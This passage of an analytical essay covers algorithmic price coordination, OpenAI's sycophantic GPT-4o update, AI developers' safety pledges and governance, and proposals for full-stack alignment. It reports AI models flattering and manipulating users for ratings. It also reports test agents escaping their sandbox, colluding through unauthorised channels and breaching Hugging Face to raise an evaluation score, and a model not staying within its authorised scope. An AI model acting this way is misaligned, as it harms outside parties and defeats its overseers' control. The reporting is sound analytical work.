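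This does not prove that anyone agreed to fix prices. Two programs could each learn to avoid price cuts, or two stations could use the same supplier's program with similar settings. In either case, the software would serve the stations that bought it, and making it follow their goals more faithfully would not help drivers. In Korinek and Balwit's terms, this is a failure of social alignment but not of direct alignment.

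### RealPage and rental prices

RealPage, a Texas company, sells software that recommends rents to American landlords. The Department of Justice's case against the company relied on more than a pattern of prices. The department alleged that RealPage used confidential data from competing landlords to align their prices. According to National Mortgage Professional's *RealPage Settles With Justice Department In Software Steering Suit*, it also objected to features that limited price cuts and to meetings at which competing property managers shared sensitive information.

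The two sides announced a settlement in November 2025. ProPublica reports that RealPage agreed to stop offering software that uses competitors' confidential data to recommend rents, and to stop collecting such data through market surveys. Reed Smith, a law firm, adds that the company must redesign some pricing features, accept a court-approved monitor and help the government in its case against landlords. Rico (2025) reported for the Associated Press that RealPage paid no damages and admitted no wrongdoing.

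The settlement needed a judge's approval, which *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval* (MLex, 2026) reported on 18 May 2026, although its summary calls the approval preliminary. Two large landlords in the same case, Greystar and LivCor, have also settled. The judge gave final approval to Greystar's settlement in March 2026, according to *Judge OKs Greystar Deal In DOJ's RealPage Price-Fixing Suit* (Fowler, 2026). *Final Judgment Entered As To LivCor In Rental Market Software Antitrust Dispute* (Mealey's, 2026) reported a final judgment on LivCor in July.

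These terms restrict the data the software can use but don't change its objective. RealPage can still sell a program designed to find the most profitable rent, but the program may not use competitors' confidential data when recommending rents, and the company may not train its models on data from active leases. *RealPage, DOJ, and the New "Rules" of Algorithmic Rent Pricing*, by another law firm, Taft, calls the case "much ado about nothing" and expects most landlords to carry on much as before. That may be too dismissive, since confidential data could reveal what terms a competitor would actually accept to fill an empty flat. Comparing rents before and after the change, in cities where many landlords used the software, would help settle the question.

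The remedy would do little about the German petrol stations, because petrol prices are public and a program can learn to follow a rival's prices without confidential data. In 2025 New York passed a law barring landlords from using software that coordinates rents between them, and California's Assembly Bill 325 prohibited companies in any industry from using a shared pricing algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade. Neither law clearly covers two separate programs that learn not to undercut each other, because the companies using them have made no agreement.

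### A chatbot that became too agreeable

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model ChatGPT then used, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains in unusual detail how this happened.

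OpenAI trains its models with several rewards at once, for things such as correctness, safety, compliance with its Model Spec and whether users like the answers. The April update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This signal is often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a better one. This reward and other changes in the update had each looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

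For example, suppose a candid answer scores 7 on the main reward and 4 on user ratings, while a flattering answer scores 5 and 9. The model learns to give whichever answer has the higher weighted average of the two scores.

| Weight on user ratings | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.0 | 5.0 |
| 15% | 6.55 | 5.6 |
| 30% | 6.1 | 6.2 |

If two teams each propose adding 15 per cent to the weight on user ratings, both changes pass when tested separately, but together they make flattery the better strategy.

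The tests before release missed the problem for a related reason. OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, but none of those used to approve releases measured sycophancy. In small trials, users seemed to like the new model. These trials relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that had been used in training, so they were poorly suited to revealing flaws in those ratings. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the favourable results and released the model. It later called this the wrong decision.

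The proxy therefore failed twice, once in training the model and once in the company's decision to release it. Better training might have prevented the first failure, but the second came from how the company weighed different kinds of evidence. A rule that let expert testers block a release could have stopped the update even with the faulty reward.

OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on Sunday 27 April and began to restore the previous version the next day. It then promised to add tests for sycophancy to its release process, to treat behaviour problems as reasons to block a release even when user trials look good, and sometimes to let volunteers try a model earlier. OpenAI's earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction.

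The sycophantic update was mainly a failure of direct alignment, since the Model Spec explicitly discourages sycophancy. But the favourable trials also show a commercial temptation, because a company that simply gave users what they rated highly would have kept the update. Long-term satisfaction is a better measure of what is good for the user, but it doesn't measure the effects on other people. For example, an angry man may stay satisfied for years with a chatbot that encouraged him to send his sister a cruel message.

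### What observation can show about cause

Milli and colleagues compared two feeds for the same person at the same time, so differences between users cannot explain their results. However, engagement ranking also affects the chronological feed, because people often follow accounts that an algorithm has shown them, and those who post learn what attracts attention. If ranking had made everyone's tweets angrier, the extra anger would have appeared in both feeds, so comparing them would not have revealed it.

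The randomised experiments have the same limitation, because they change the feed for only a small number of people. If only a few thousand readers have a different feed, a politician who writes harsh posts to attract attention has no reason to stop. Stray and colleagues expect a change to the whole platform to have a larger effect for this reason. A platform could test this by changing the ranking for entire regions instead of individual users, but outsiders cannot do so without its help.

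When nothing is randomised, several causes can change at once. A petrol brand's headquarters might introduce pricing software and reduce discounts as part of the same new strategy. Both changes could raise margins, and the method that Assad and colleagues used would attribute the whole increase to the software. Their results for pairs of stations make this less likely, since a new strategy at one brand should also have raised margins where only that brand's station adopted the software. OpenAI had a similar problem with its update, which combined several changes. It could have retrained the model several times, leaving out one change each time, but its published account contains only an early assessment of the changes' combined effect.

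An operator's intentions are even harder to observe. Gauthier and colleagues found that X's algorithm favoured conservative posts in 2023, after Elon Musk had bought the company. They cite an earlier study that found a similar tendency when Twitter introduced its algorithm in 2016. The tendency in 2023 could have come from predicting engagement, from Musk's intervention, or from one replacing the other over time.

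An operator's response to a harm is some evidence of whether it wanted the result. OpenAI withdrew its update within days, as one would expect if it had not. RealPage changed its software only after the government sued, which fits a product that benefited its customers at tenants' expense. But a company may also withdraw a profitable product because it fears bad publicity, or defend a harmless one because it thinks the accusation is wrong. It also helps to know what the operator would lose by fixing the problem. If X could reduce polarisation and keep users longer but chose not to, lost viewing time would not explain its choice, and one would have to look at what its managers knew and what else they wanted.

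## Case reports of AI companies' safety commitments

Unlike most companies that run social feeds or pricing software, several AI developers have said in advance what they would do if their software turned out to be harmful. Their policies make the training or release of a model depend on safety tests, so outsiders can compare what a developer promised with what it did when keeping the promise became expensive.

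### Anthropic withdraws a pledge

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. A later version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), still described the policy as a public promise not to train or release a model that could cause a catastrophe until safeguards kept the risk acceptably low. Under the policy's if-then rules, Anthropic had to introduce stricter safeguards against misuse and theft if, for instance, a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

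Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the unconditional promise. It lists the measures that the company plans to take whatever its competitors do, and a more demanding set for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone. The company's main reason is a collective action problem. If one careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the developer that paused could no longer do safety research at the frontier.

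Anthropic (2026) also gave practical reasons for the change. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests were too weak to show that the risk was high. More powerful models were available before longer laboratory studies could be finished. Governments had also done less than Anthropic had hoped. Some of the later safeguards, such as security good enough to stop the most capable state hackers, were probably beyond any single company. Anthropic could have kept the pledge and defined those safeguards loosely enough to meet them, but it thought this would defeat the purpose.

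The pledge had some effect while it was practical to keep. Anthropic credits it with pushing staff to build better filters for dangerous requests, and says the stricter safeguards it introduced in May 2025 came at a reasonable cost. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of Anthropic's. Anthropic withdrew the promise before its models reached levels that might have required it to stop development. The withdrawal is consistent with a company keeping safety promises only while they require little sacrifice, but also with a company honestly discovering limits to what it could achieve alone.

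*Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the research centre GovAI, argues that admitting constraints is better than keeping commitments a company won't follow in practice. But it also raises the concern that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

### When Anthropic would still delay

The new policy still contains promises to delay, but they depend on what competitors do. They apply to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines for now as models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one.

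| What Anthropic can establish | What it promises |
|---|---|
| It has such a model, or soon will, and no competitor is close | To delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
| Every competitor with such a model can make that case | To delay until its own precautions are at least as good |
| A competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could afford | To try hard to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
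| Competitors are close and some have weak safeguards | No specific promise to delay |

The last row follows from the other three and describes the situation in which the race model predicts the most danger. Anthropic promises to delay only if it has "clear evidence" that it leads or "strong evidence" that all its competitors are careful. It expects that it will often not know enough to be sure and will have to use its judgement.

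A promise to match other companies can help when another company has already become more careful. Suppose two developers each promise to be as careful as the other. They keep their promises whether both are careful or both are careless. If both are careless, one has to become careful first, or an outsider has to get both to change at once. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* still has an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

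Elsewhere, the policy relies on publicity. Anthropic must publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months and a "roadmap" of safety goals, which it grades itself. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company completed one goal in October, almost three months early. The goal was to develop an internal method for finding ways around its biological and chemical weapons filters that worked at least as well as paying hundreds of outsiders to look for them. The work is useful, and the public deadline may have helped to get it done. But Anthropic chose the goal, designed the comparison and judged the result. Meeting the goal also doesn't establish that the filters would stop a well-funded attacker.

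### Calling for a slowdown while speeding up

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly called for a slower pace of AI development. Amodei (2026) summarises the proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*: companies would give outside evaluators access like an employee's, democratic governments and the industry would jointly govern the pace, and the United States would seek coordination with China on safety while keeping its export controls. Anthropic committed only to giving evaluators this access.

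That autumn METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, was studying Anthropic's internal research at the company's invitation. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the investigation took 11 weeks. METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's combined benchmark had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, and attributed most of it, as of October 2026, to AI. Staff using the best internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive, but this figure comes from informal polls and interviews.

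Anthropic removed much of METR's evidence from the public version. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that explaining the speed-up would give away commercially sensitive information and help others accelerate too. Both reasons may be sincere, but since both favor withholding the details, outsiders cannot tell how much each one mattered.

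The acceleration brought Anthropic close to a threshold in its policy. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article with a bot credited as co-author, Anthropic's August risk report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR saw the full version and calculated 1.97 from its figures. On 9 November, Anthropic wrote that its newest released model probably did not meet the threshold. The next day, in an amendment to its IPO prospectus, it said that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

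Under the February wording, meeting the threshold would oblige Anthropic to pause only if there were also clear evidence that no competitor was close. Such evidence would be hard to find, because OpenAI says it is making strong progress towards an automated AI researcher.

The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports Amodei's 30 November announcement that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build later ones. Anthropic had also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. The 14-day wait is less than a quarter of the 60 to 90 days Amodei recommends. The difference matters if new models arrive quickly. If a new model appeared every six weeks, a 14-day wait would keep Anthropic from using each one this way for a third of its time as the newest model, while a 60-day wait would last until after its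 successor had appeared.

The collective action argument implies that a company can sincerely want everyone to slow down while refusing to do so alone. But a company could also call for a joint slowdown because it expects none to happen and likes the publicity. Decisions that involve a sacrifice are better evidence of its motives than essays. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz describes an exchange in which the policy advocate Nathan Calvin listed Anthropic's huge orders for computing power and its weaker scaling policy. Amodei replied with a list that included delaying the Mythos model, filtering biology questions aggressively and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz accepts that these choices involved sacrifices. The two lists are compatible if Anthropic gives up revenue for safety in many individual decisions but will not give up its place at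 the frontier.

Amodei argues that staying there is good for safety. He calls this a "race to the top", in which a leading company's good practices spread because staff, customers and journalists reward them. He says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them, and that those companies then take more interest in it. His argument resembles the models in which caution wins customers. This mechanism can work for practices that recruits notice and rivals can copy cheaply, but a long pause is expensive and unattractive to a company that is behind.

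### What OpenAI did with its warnings

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the cybersecurity skills of several of its models, with some safeguards reduced. It intended the models to work on set tasks inside a test environment. In its summary of the incident, OpenAI says they communicated through unauthorised channels, got onto the internet and entered other organisations' systems. One of these systems belonged to Hugging Face. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the models were trying to score higher on the evaluation. The score was therefore a proxy objective, and the harm fell on companies that had no part in the test.

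OpenAI's technical staff, or at least its systems, had produced evidence of the problem before the Hugging Face breach. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* coverage dates the start of the behaviour to May, more than two months before the breach, and reports that OpenAI considered the incident as much a failure of alignment as of security. Axios's *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says the company missed some signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments and failed to act on others. A better test for misaligned behaviour would not have helped unless someone had acted on the result.

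Most of the published evidence about those missed warnings comes from OpenAI itself. The company asked two independent groups, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse the incident, but Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI limited them to events between 7 and 13 July. Their 91-page report can help explain how the agents cooperated, but it does not cover the decisions OpenAI made in May and June, which matter more for understanding how a company treats bad news.

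After the breach OpenAI acted more decisively. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the incident had forced it to pause model training. In August the company specified that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on models intended for release, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In September it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release publicly in October. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that it did so because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

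OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra contrasts with the sycophancy episode of 2025, when the company released an update although some testers had doubts. OpenAI may have learned from its mistakes, or ignoring a warning may have become riskier, since another breach so soon after July would have brought lawsuits, lost customers and political trouble. OpenAI also had less to lose by shelving the model because it already had GPT-6 Astra to sell.

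The case is also easy in one respect, because OpenAI had commercial reasons to act, like the company in the tax example that could raise its own profit by repairing its AI. A model that exceeds its instructions is a problem for its operator as well as for everyone else, so fixing it improves what Korinek and Balwit call direct alignment. A harder test would be a model that did exactly what paying customers wanted but harmed other people.

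### Who can overrule management

Both companies have a body that is supposed to put the public interest above profit. OpenAI's is the original non-profit. A recapitalisation in October 2025 turned the business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must also consider a stated public purpose. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept about 26 per cent of the shares and the right to appoint and remove the company's directors.

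OpenAI's agreements with the attorneys general of Delaware and California gave the non-profit further protection. On questions of safety and security, the company's directors must consider only its mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The non-profit's safety committee can require precautions and halt a release. But the two boards had mostly the same members when the agreements took effect, so the non-profit's independence depends partly on whether directors are willing to overrule decisions they helped make for the company. The non-profit's wealth also depends on the company's share price.

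Anthropic, also a public benefit corporation, has a Long-Term Benefit Trust with no financial stake in the company. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* explains that the trust can elect and remove a majority of the board. The seven founders will control 50.1 per cent of the votes on general shareholder matters, so public investors will not be able to outvote them. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that the trust cannot dismiss the chief executive directly and would have to work through the directors it appoints.

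| | OpenAI Foundation | Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Directors it can choose | All | A majority |
| Financial stake | About 26 per cent at recapitalisation | None |
| Direct power over a release | Its safety committee can halt one | None in general, but it must approve some risk reports |

The approval power in the last row comes from the scaling policy. Normally the chief executive and a designated safety officer decide whether a risk report is good enough. If they justify going ahead largely by arguing that other developers' models are dangerous anyway, the board and the trust must both approve. This gives the trust a say when the company relies on an argument that competition makes tempting. However, the board need only consult the trust before changing the policy.

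There is also some doubt about who would win a serious conflict. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (thezvi), Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. He thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance, without a specific focus on AI safety. A columnist in the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) complains that ordinary shareholders must rely on the founders to do the right thing. That complaint is about accountability, but limiting shareholders' power may also make it easier for Anthropic to turn down profitable work, which it warns investors it may do.

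Neither structure removes the need for money. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, while the Los Angeles Times reports revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026. At that rate, the commitments equal about 25 years of revenue, so the company needs to keep growing very quickly. Even trustees who own no shares would have to consider that a long pause might leave the company unable to pay for the computing power it had agreed to buy.

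### The limits of self-reported cases

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, from a group of experts led by computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, treats the underlying difficulty as a market failure in which developers gain from releasing models quickly while others bear much of the possible harm. The report also finds only limited evidence about how well voluntary safety measures work.

The cases of Anthropic and OpenAI add little to that evidence, because the companies decide what to disclose. Suppose a developer gets worrying results from ten tests, delays a release after two of them and publishes only those two. To outsiders, the company would appear to act on every worrying result, when it acted on only two of the ten.

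We also don't know what the companies would have done without their policies. Anthropic might have built its filters anyway to avoid a scandal, and OpenAI might have shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because big customers objected. Two well-known American companies are also a poor guide to developers that publish no safety policy. The cases show that a company can withdraw a commitment after more than two years and can overlook a technical warning until the problem causes visible damage, but they don't show how often either happens.

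### Rules from outside

Amodei says that nobody should treat self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution. In the letter "Pacing the Frontier", published in July, AI researchers wrote that the world lacked the tools to slow frontier development deliberately and asked the American government to support an international effort to create them. OpenAI had taken a similar position in its June report, which The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quotes as saying that democratic governments, not companies acting alone, must ultimately set the rules.

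The main American response so far is voluntary. In September, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press, in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), reported that the accord provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Nobody can enforce the accord in court, but it may still help solve the collective action problem if each company believes the others will comply. Outside auditors could give them reason to believe it.

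Evaluators' access is the weak point in these commitments. Mowshowitz says in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies have let evaluators in but have not given them the full employee-like access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. When a signatory limits what an auditor can see, its competitors can rely less on the audit.

Illinois has made auditing a legal requirement with SB 315, so audits are harder to avoid, but an audit's value also depends on what the auditor checks. Anthropic's scaling policy already provides for an outside review roughly once a year, which checks whether the company followed its procedures, not whether its models are safe. Anthropic could pass every review without ever pausing development, since its policy doesn't require a pause when careless competitors are close behind.

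The federal government has shown that it can stop a release. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks in 2026 to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 because of officials' concerns. These interventions took effect quickly, but the government had published few rules for them, so companies could not easily predict what would trigger the next one.

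Clearer rules require a threshold, and developers are trying to influence where it is set. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Writes Its Own Rules for Shutting Down AI* describes a draft bill that Anthropic has been showing to legislators. The bill would let the government block a model only if there was a foreseeable and imminent risk that the model would cause over $1 billion in damage or leave more than 50 people dead or seriously injured. Only harm from biological weapons, cyberattacks or models that had escaped their developer's control would count. In November Amodei proposed a broader outline for legislation, with independent testing, embedded evaluators and limits on how fast AI can improve itself. He also said that states should be free to go further in most areas, and that obeying the new law should not protect a company from being sued.

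The European Union has the strongest formal powers of the three. Under its AI Act, the European Commission can demand information about general-purpose models, evaluate them itself and require a developer to reduce serious risks. It can also restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the European market, and can fine the developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the largest fine would be €1.5 billion. A developer that expected to gain more than that by staying ahead might pay the fine, so the power to take a model off the market is probably the stronger deterrent. But such an order would not necessarily stop a developer from using the model internally, and the acceleration that METR measured at Anthropic came from models the company had not released.

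## Proposals to align AI and institutions together

Developers mostly work on models and regulators mostly work on companies. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient*, argues that success in either field alone will not be enough. Aligned models can form a harmful group, and a group that works as intended can still harm the society around it. As he puts it, alignment does not compose, so people have to establish it again at each level.

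In one of his examples, a small gang of hackers can break into familiar systems but finds a target that runs on software they don't know. An AI system explains the software, helps them interpret its logs and adapts some existing code. Each answer is permissible and could equally help an honest engineer. Together, the answers may enable an attack that the gang would otherwise have abandoned.

Feedback can also turn acceptable actions into harmful results, as in LaCroix's example of predictive policing. Großmann cites work by Ensign and colleagues showing that such predictions can run out of control even if police accurately record crime wherever they go. If the software sends every patrol to the district with more recorded crime, it gets no new data on the other district.

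The experimental evidence is less conclusive. Großmann draws on the studies of AI groups by Shen and colleagues and by De Marzo and colleagues, but acknowledges that none of the experiments he cites showed that the agents were perfectly aligned beforehand. The Hugging Face attack is similarly ambiguous. He quotes one agent that recognised the attack was out of scope but reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue". The other agents influenced it, but a well-aligned agent would presumably have refused.

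The claim is easier to defend as a point of logic. If a system is aligned when it does what its operator intends, then the obedient AI in the tax example is aligned and still produces more than is good for society. One could avoid this result by calling a system aligned only if its effects turn out well for everyone. Großmann objects that people could then call any system misaligned as soon as something went wrong. Suppose an AI system had invented the transformer, the design behind present-day language models, in 2000. If transformers later caused great harm, that system would count as misaligned in retrospect under this definition. He prefers the approach of negligence law, which judges an action by what people could have known at the time.

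### The claim that alignment is unsolvable

Großmann also makes the stronger claim that nobody can guarantee that a complex system will meet its target in every situation it may encounter. He supports this partly by citing Agarwal's (2026) proof that checking a simple kind of neural network for an alignment property over all possible inputs is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. For systems powerful enough to run any program, no method can always give the right answer.

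These are worst-case results. Many timetabling problems are NP-hard too, yet schools produce timetables every year. Großmann accepts that the proofs do not show that every restricted system is hard to check, but he thinks the worst case matters because rare failures add up. If a system fails once in a million uses and people use it 100 million times a day, it fails about 100 times a day. How much this matters depends on the severity of the failures, which could range from a rude email to an attack on a power grid.

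The argument that alignment does not compose holds even if this stronger claim is wrong, because a model with a perfect guarantee could still have helped the hackers. But the argument shows only that somebody has to work on institutions as well as models. Großmann's proposals don't require a common theory. He wants researchers to keep monitoring AI's effects on society after deployment, and developers to coordinate directly with, for example, a public office that AI-written submissions have begun to overwhelm.

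### How a value gets lost

In *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues make a more ambitious case for joint work. They argue that AI systems and institutions both fail partly because they work with poor representations of what people value. The "stack" runs from individual users through AI systems and companies to markets and governments.

Suppose a woman opens a social media app to keep in touch with an old friend. She reads two of the friend's posts and then watches strangers' videos for 40 minutes. The recommendation system records a long period of engagement, the company counts her as a daily active user, and investors see quarterly revenue from the advertisements she watched. If she and her friend had talked by phone instead, she would have got more of what she wanted, but all these figures would have been lower. The Meaning Alignment Institute's *Introducing Full-Stack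 Alignment*, which announces the research programme, follows this chain from the recommendation system to the company, the market and finally regulators, who see only compliance reports and requests to take down posts.

Edelman and colleagues give two more reasons the stack fails. People struggle to express collective goals once a simple measure dominates the debate. When schools and politicians argue about test scores, for instance, voters may never discuss whether they want schools to produce creative citizens. Correction is also slow, because laws take years to change and technology changes faster.

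### Why preferences and plain text fall short

Economists usually represent what people want as a preference ordering, which ranks options without recording the reasons. A man who puts his career before his family may be ambitious or giving in to social pressure, but the ranking is the same either way. Some economists try to address this problem by excluding choices made under conditions such as addiction. Edelman and colleagues reply that somebody then has to decide which conditions disqualify a choice, and the ranking provides no basis for that decision.

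Rankings also leave people with little to discuss. One group may defend free speech because it helps people find the truth, while another wants limits on harmful speech to protect human dignity. They could debate these reasons and perhaps find a rule that respects both. Opposite rankings leave out these reasons, so the disagreement looks like a difference in taste. Rankings don't explain social practices well either. People applaud because applause is how an audience shows appreciation, but a model of private preferences has to treat clapping as a pleasure in itself or as a means to some other benefit.

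AI developers increasingly write values down in ordinary language instead. Edelman and colleagues imagine a model told to be helpful and a student who asks it for the answers to a take-home exam. The model could help him pass by answering, help him learn by refusing, or explain the concepts without giving the answers. If nothing specifies how helpfulness relates to learning and honesty, the model may choose differently each time, as GPT-4 did when it applied Asimov's laws in the imaginary elevator. Adding "but be safe" to the instruction after an accident could make the model refuse all medical advice. Values written as free text can also include political slogans, which may express a considered position or just loyalty to a group.

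This criticism applies to unstructured text. Edelman and colleagues exempt law because it comes with precedents and methods of interpretation. They do not exempt OpenAI's Model Spec, which also has some structure. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) describes the Model Spec's layered hierarchy for settling conflicts between instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. That hierarchy helps determine whose instruction takes priority, but not what "helpful" means in the exam case.

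### Thick models of value

Edelman and colleagues propose "thick models of value", a broad class of structured representations that would meet three requirements. They must separate values from habits, fads and addictions, so that a company cannot mistake compulsive scrolling for connection. They must represent the norms and goals that people share, as well as individual wants. And they must apply to new situations in ways that people can trace back to values they have already endorsed.

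Proponents of thick models compare them to grammar, which limits the form of a sentence without dictating what anyone says. A thick model might accept as values only things that people consider part of living well, which would rule out "acquiring wealth" if wealth is only a means to something else. It might accept a norm only if a community practises it. It could also record how one value improves on another. For example, honesty and tact sometimes conflict, and respect for the other person may explain when each should come first.

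The most developed example is Moral Graph Elicitation, by Klingefjord and colleagues. A language model interviews people about a difficult case, such as how ChatGPT should answer a Christian girl who is considering an abortion, and asks what they would pay attention to when choosing a good answer. People who began with "Don't do it, as it says in the Bible" went on to mention whether the girl could talk to mentors with more life experience, and whether she could connect the choice to her own faith and conscience. Participants then judge whether someone becomes wiser by moving from one such value to another in that situation. An algorithm uses the graph of these judgements to find the values the group considers wisest.

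Edelman and colleagues report that 89 per cent of a representative sample of Americans thought both the process and its output were fair, even if their own value did not win. This suggests that people may accept the method, but it doesn't show that a model would apply the values consistently, because the values in the graph are phrases in ordinary language that a model or a person still has to interpret.

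Other researchers have built agents that learn norms from group behaviour that individual desires don't explain. But no working stack uses the same values to guide an assistant, a company and a regulator. Edelman and colleagues describe their own approach, thick models, as still "mostly theoretical", with few existing implementations.

### Would anyone have a reason to use them?

Even if a thick model worked perfectly and the app knew that the woman wanted to keep in touch with her friend, the company would still earn more if she watched videos. The model also would not replace the advertising revenue that platforms stood to lose by hiding toxic posts in the experiment ProMarket described. Better information changes what a company does only if the company wanted to serve the value but misunderstood it, or if someone else can use the information to reward or punish the company.

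Edelman and colleagues do propose ways to change incentives. Their most concrete economic proposal is a "market intermediary" that buys services for consumers with the help of AI. It would work roughly as follows:

1. A large group of consumers lets the intermediary negotiate for them.
2. The intermediary finds out what they value about the service.
3. It agrees a contract under which the provider earns more when customers do better by those values.
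4. It assesses the results and pays the provider accordingly.

AI would make this affordable by assessing outcomes that used to be too complex or expensive to measure. Acting for thousands of people would also give the intermediary more bargaining power than any one customer has.

The Meaning Alignment Institute gives the example of a gym that earns money from its members' lasting vitality instead of membership fees. Suppose the gym has 1,000 members, each paying $30 a month. Under a new contract, an intermediary pays the gym $15 per member plus $50 for each member who reports feeling more energetic. The gym can do nothing new, offer coaching for $8,000 a month, or spend $1,000 persuading members to report feeling more energetic.

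| Gym's choice | Members reporting more energy | Monthly income less added cost, with fees | Monthly income less added cost, with the new contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 300 | $30,000 | $30,000 |
| Coaching | 500 | $22,000 | $32,000 |
| Persuading members to give better answers | 500 | $29,000 | $39,000 |

The contract makes coaching profitable, which a better description of vitality could not do alone. But it makes manipulation even more profitable, because the members' reports are a proxy objective. The intermediary would have to distinguish coaching from manipulation, and it needs an incentive to do so. If it earns a commission on each contract, it may prefer signing up gyms to inspecting them. Edelman and colleagues' open questions include how to make such contracts resistant to manipulation, how to share the risk when outcomes take years to appear, and how to account for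 the way one person's well-being depends on the community's. A contract that serves only the intermediary's customers could fail to address externalities.

They also suggest taxing activity that harms people, such as selling addictive products, at a higher rate, and using thick models to identify it. This would change incentives directly, as long as a government passed the tax and companies could not influence how their activities were classified.

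In negotiations, AI agents could commit to values as well as to specific terms. Values cover situations that the terms leave out, much as custom fills the gaps in an incomplete contract, so each side could trust the other more. However, an agent that gains by cheating also has reason to claim values it doesn't hold. Edelman and colleagues recognize the need to check an agent's integrity but do not yet have a reliable way to do it.

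One proposal for regulation is to have AI representatives act on a structured account of citizens' values, called a thick model. If a company's AI planned a project that would displace thousands of people, the representatives could negotiate limits before the company obtained its permits. They might work faster than a legislature, but the company would have to listen only if the law let them delay or block the project. A thick model could make that legal power more useful by helping the representatives ask for the right limits.

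### Who decides what counts as a value?

Filtering out whatever is not a "real" value gives power to the people who design the filter. Edelman and colleagues say they constrain only the form of values, not their content, but the abortion example suggests that form and content are hard to separate. A believer may regard obedience to scripture as the value itself, not as a slogan that stands for access to mentors. Designing the method to accept only the second description means taking a position on a religious question.

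Their best reply is that no method is neutral. A researcher who asks about preferences to learn whether someone values integrity must already know which choices would reveal it, such as telling the truth when a lie would be kinder. Stating such assumptions lets people challenge them. This is a good argument for publishing the filter, but it doesn't settle who should design the filter. Gabriel and Keeling would rely on a fair procedure, and Großmann answers that this moves the problem to deciding which procedure is fair.

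Using one representation of value throughout the stack makes the choice of representation matter more. A regulator that measures well-being differently from a company may notice something the company's measure omits, but if both use the same model of value, they miss whatever it omits. Transmitting values faithfully also doesn't ensure that they came from the public. Laukkonen and colleagues note that Chinese law requires generative AI to follow "core socialist values" set by the Communist Party, and a stack could carry those values from top to bottom without distortion.

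### Other things to work on together

Engineers and institutional reformers could also cooperate on more specific projects than a general model of value. Laukkonen and colleagues suggest they work on packages of norms that communities can add to an AI model. Sarkar and Faik (2026), in *Structural transparency of societal AI alignment through Institutional Logics*, study the decisions through which organisations give AI its values. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, ask what legal institutions markets will need once AI agents trade in them.

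| Proposal | What both fields would work on | Technical work | Institutional work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edelman and colleagues | A structured model of values | Building systems that reason with it | Using it in contracts, taxes and regulation |
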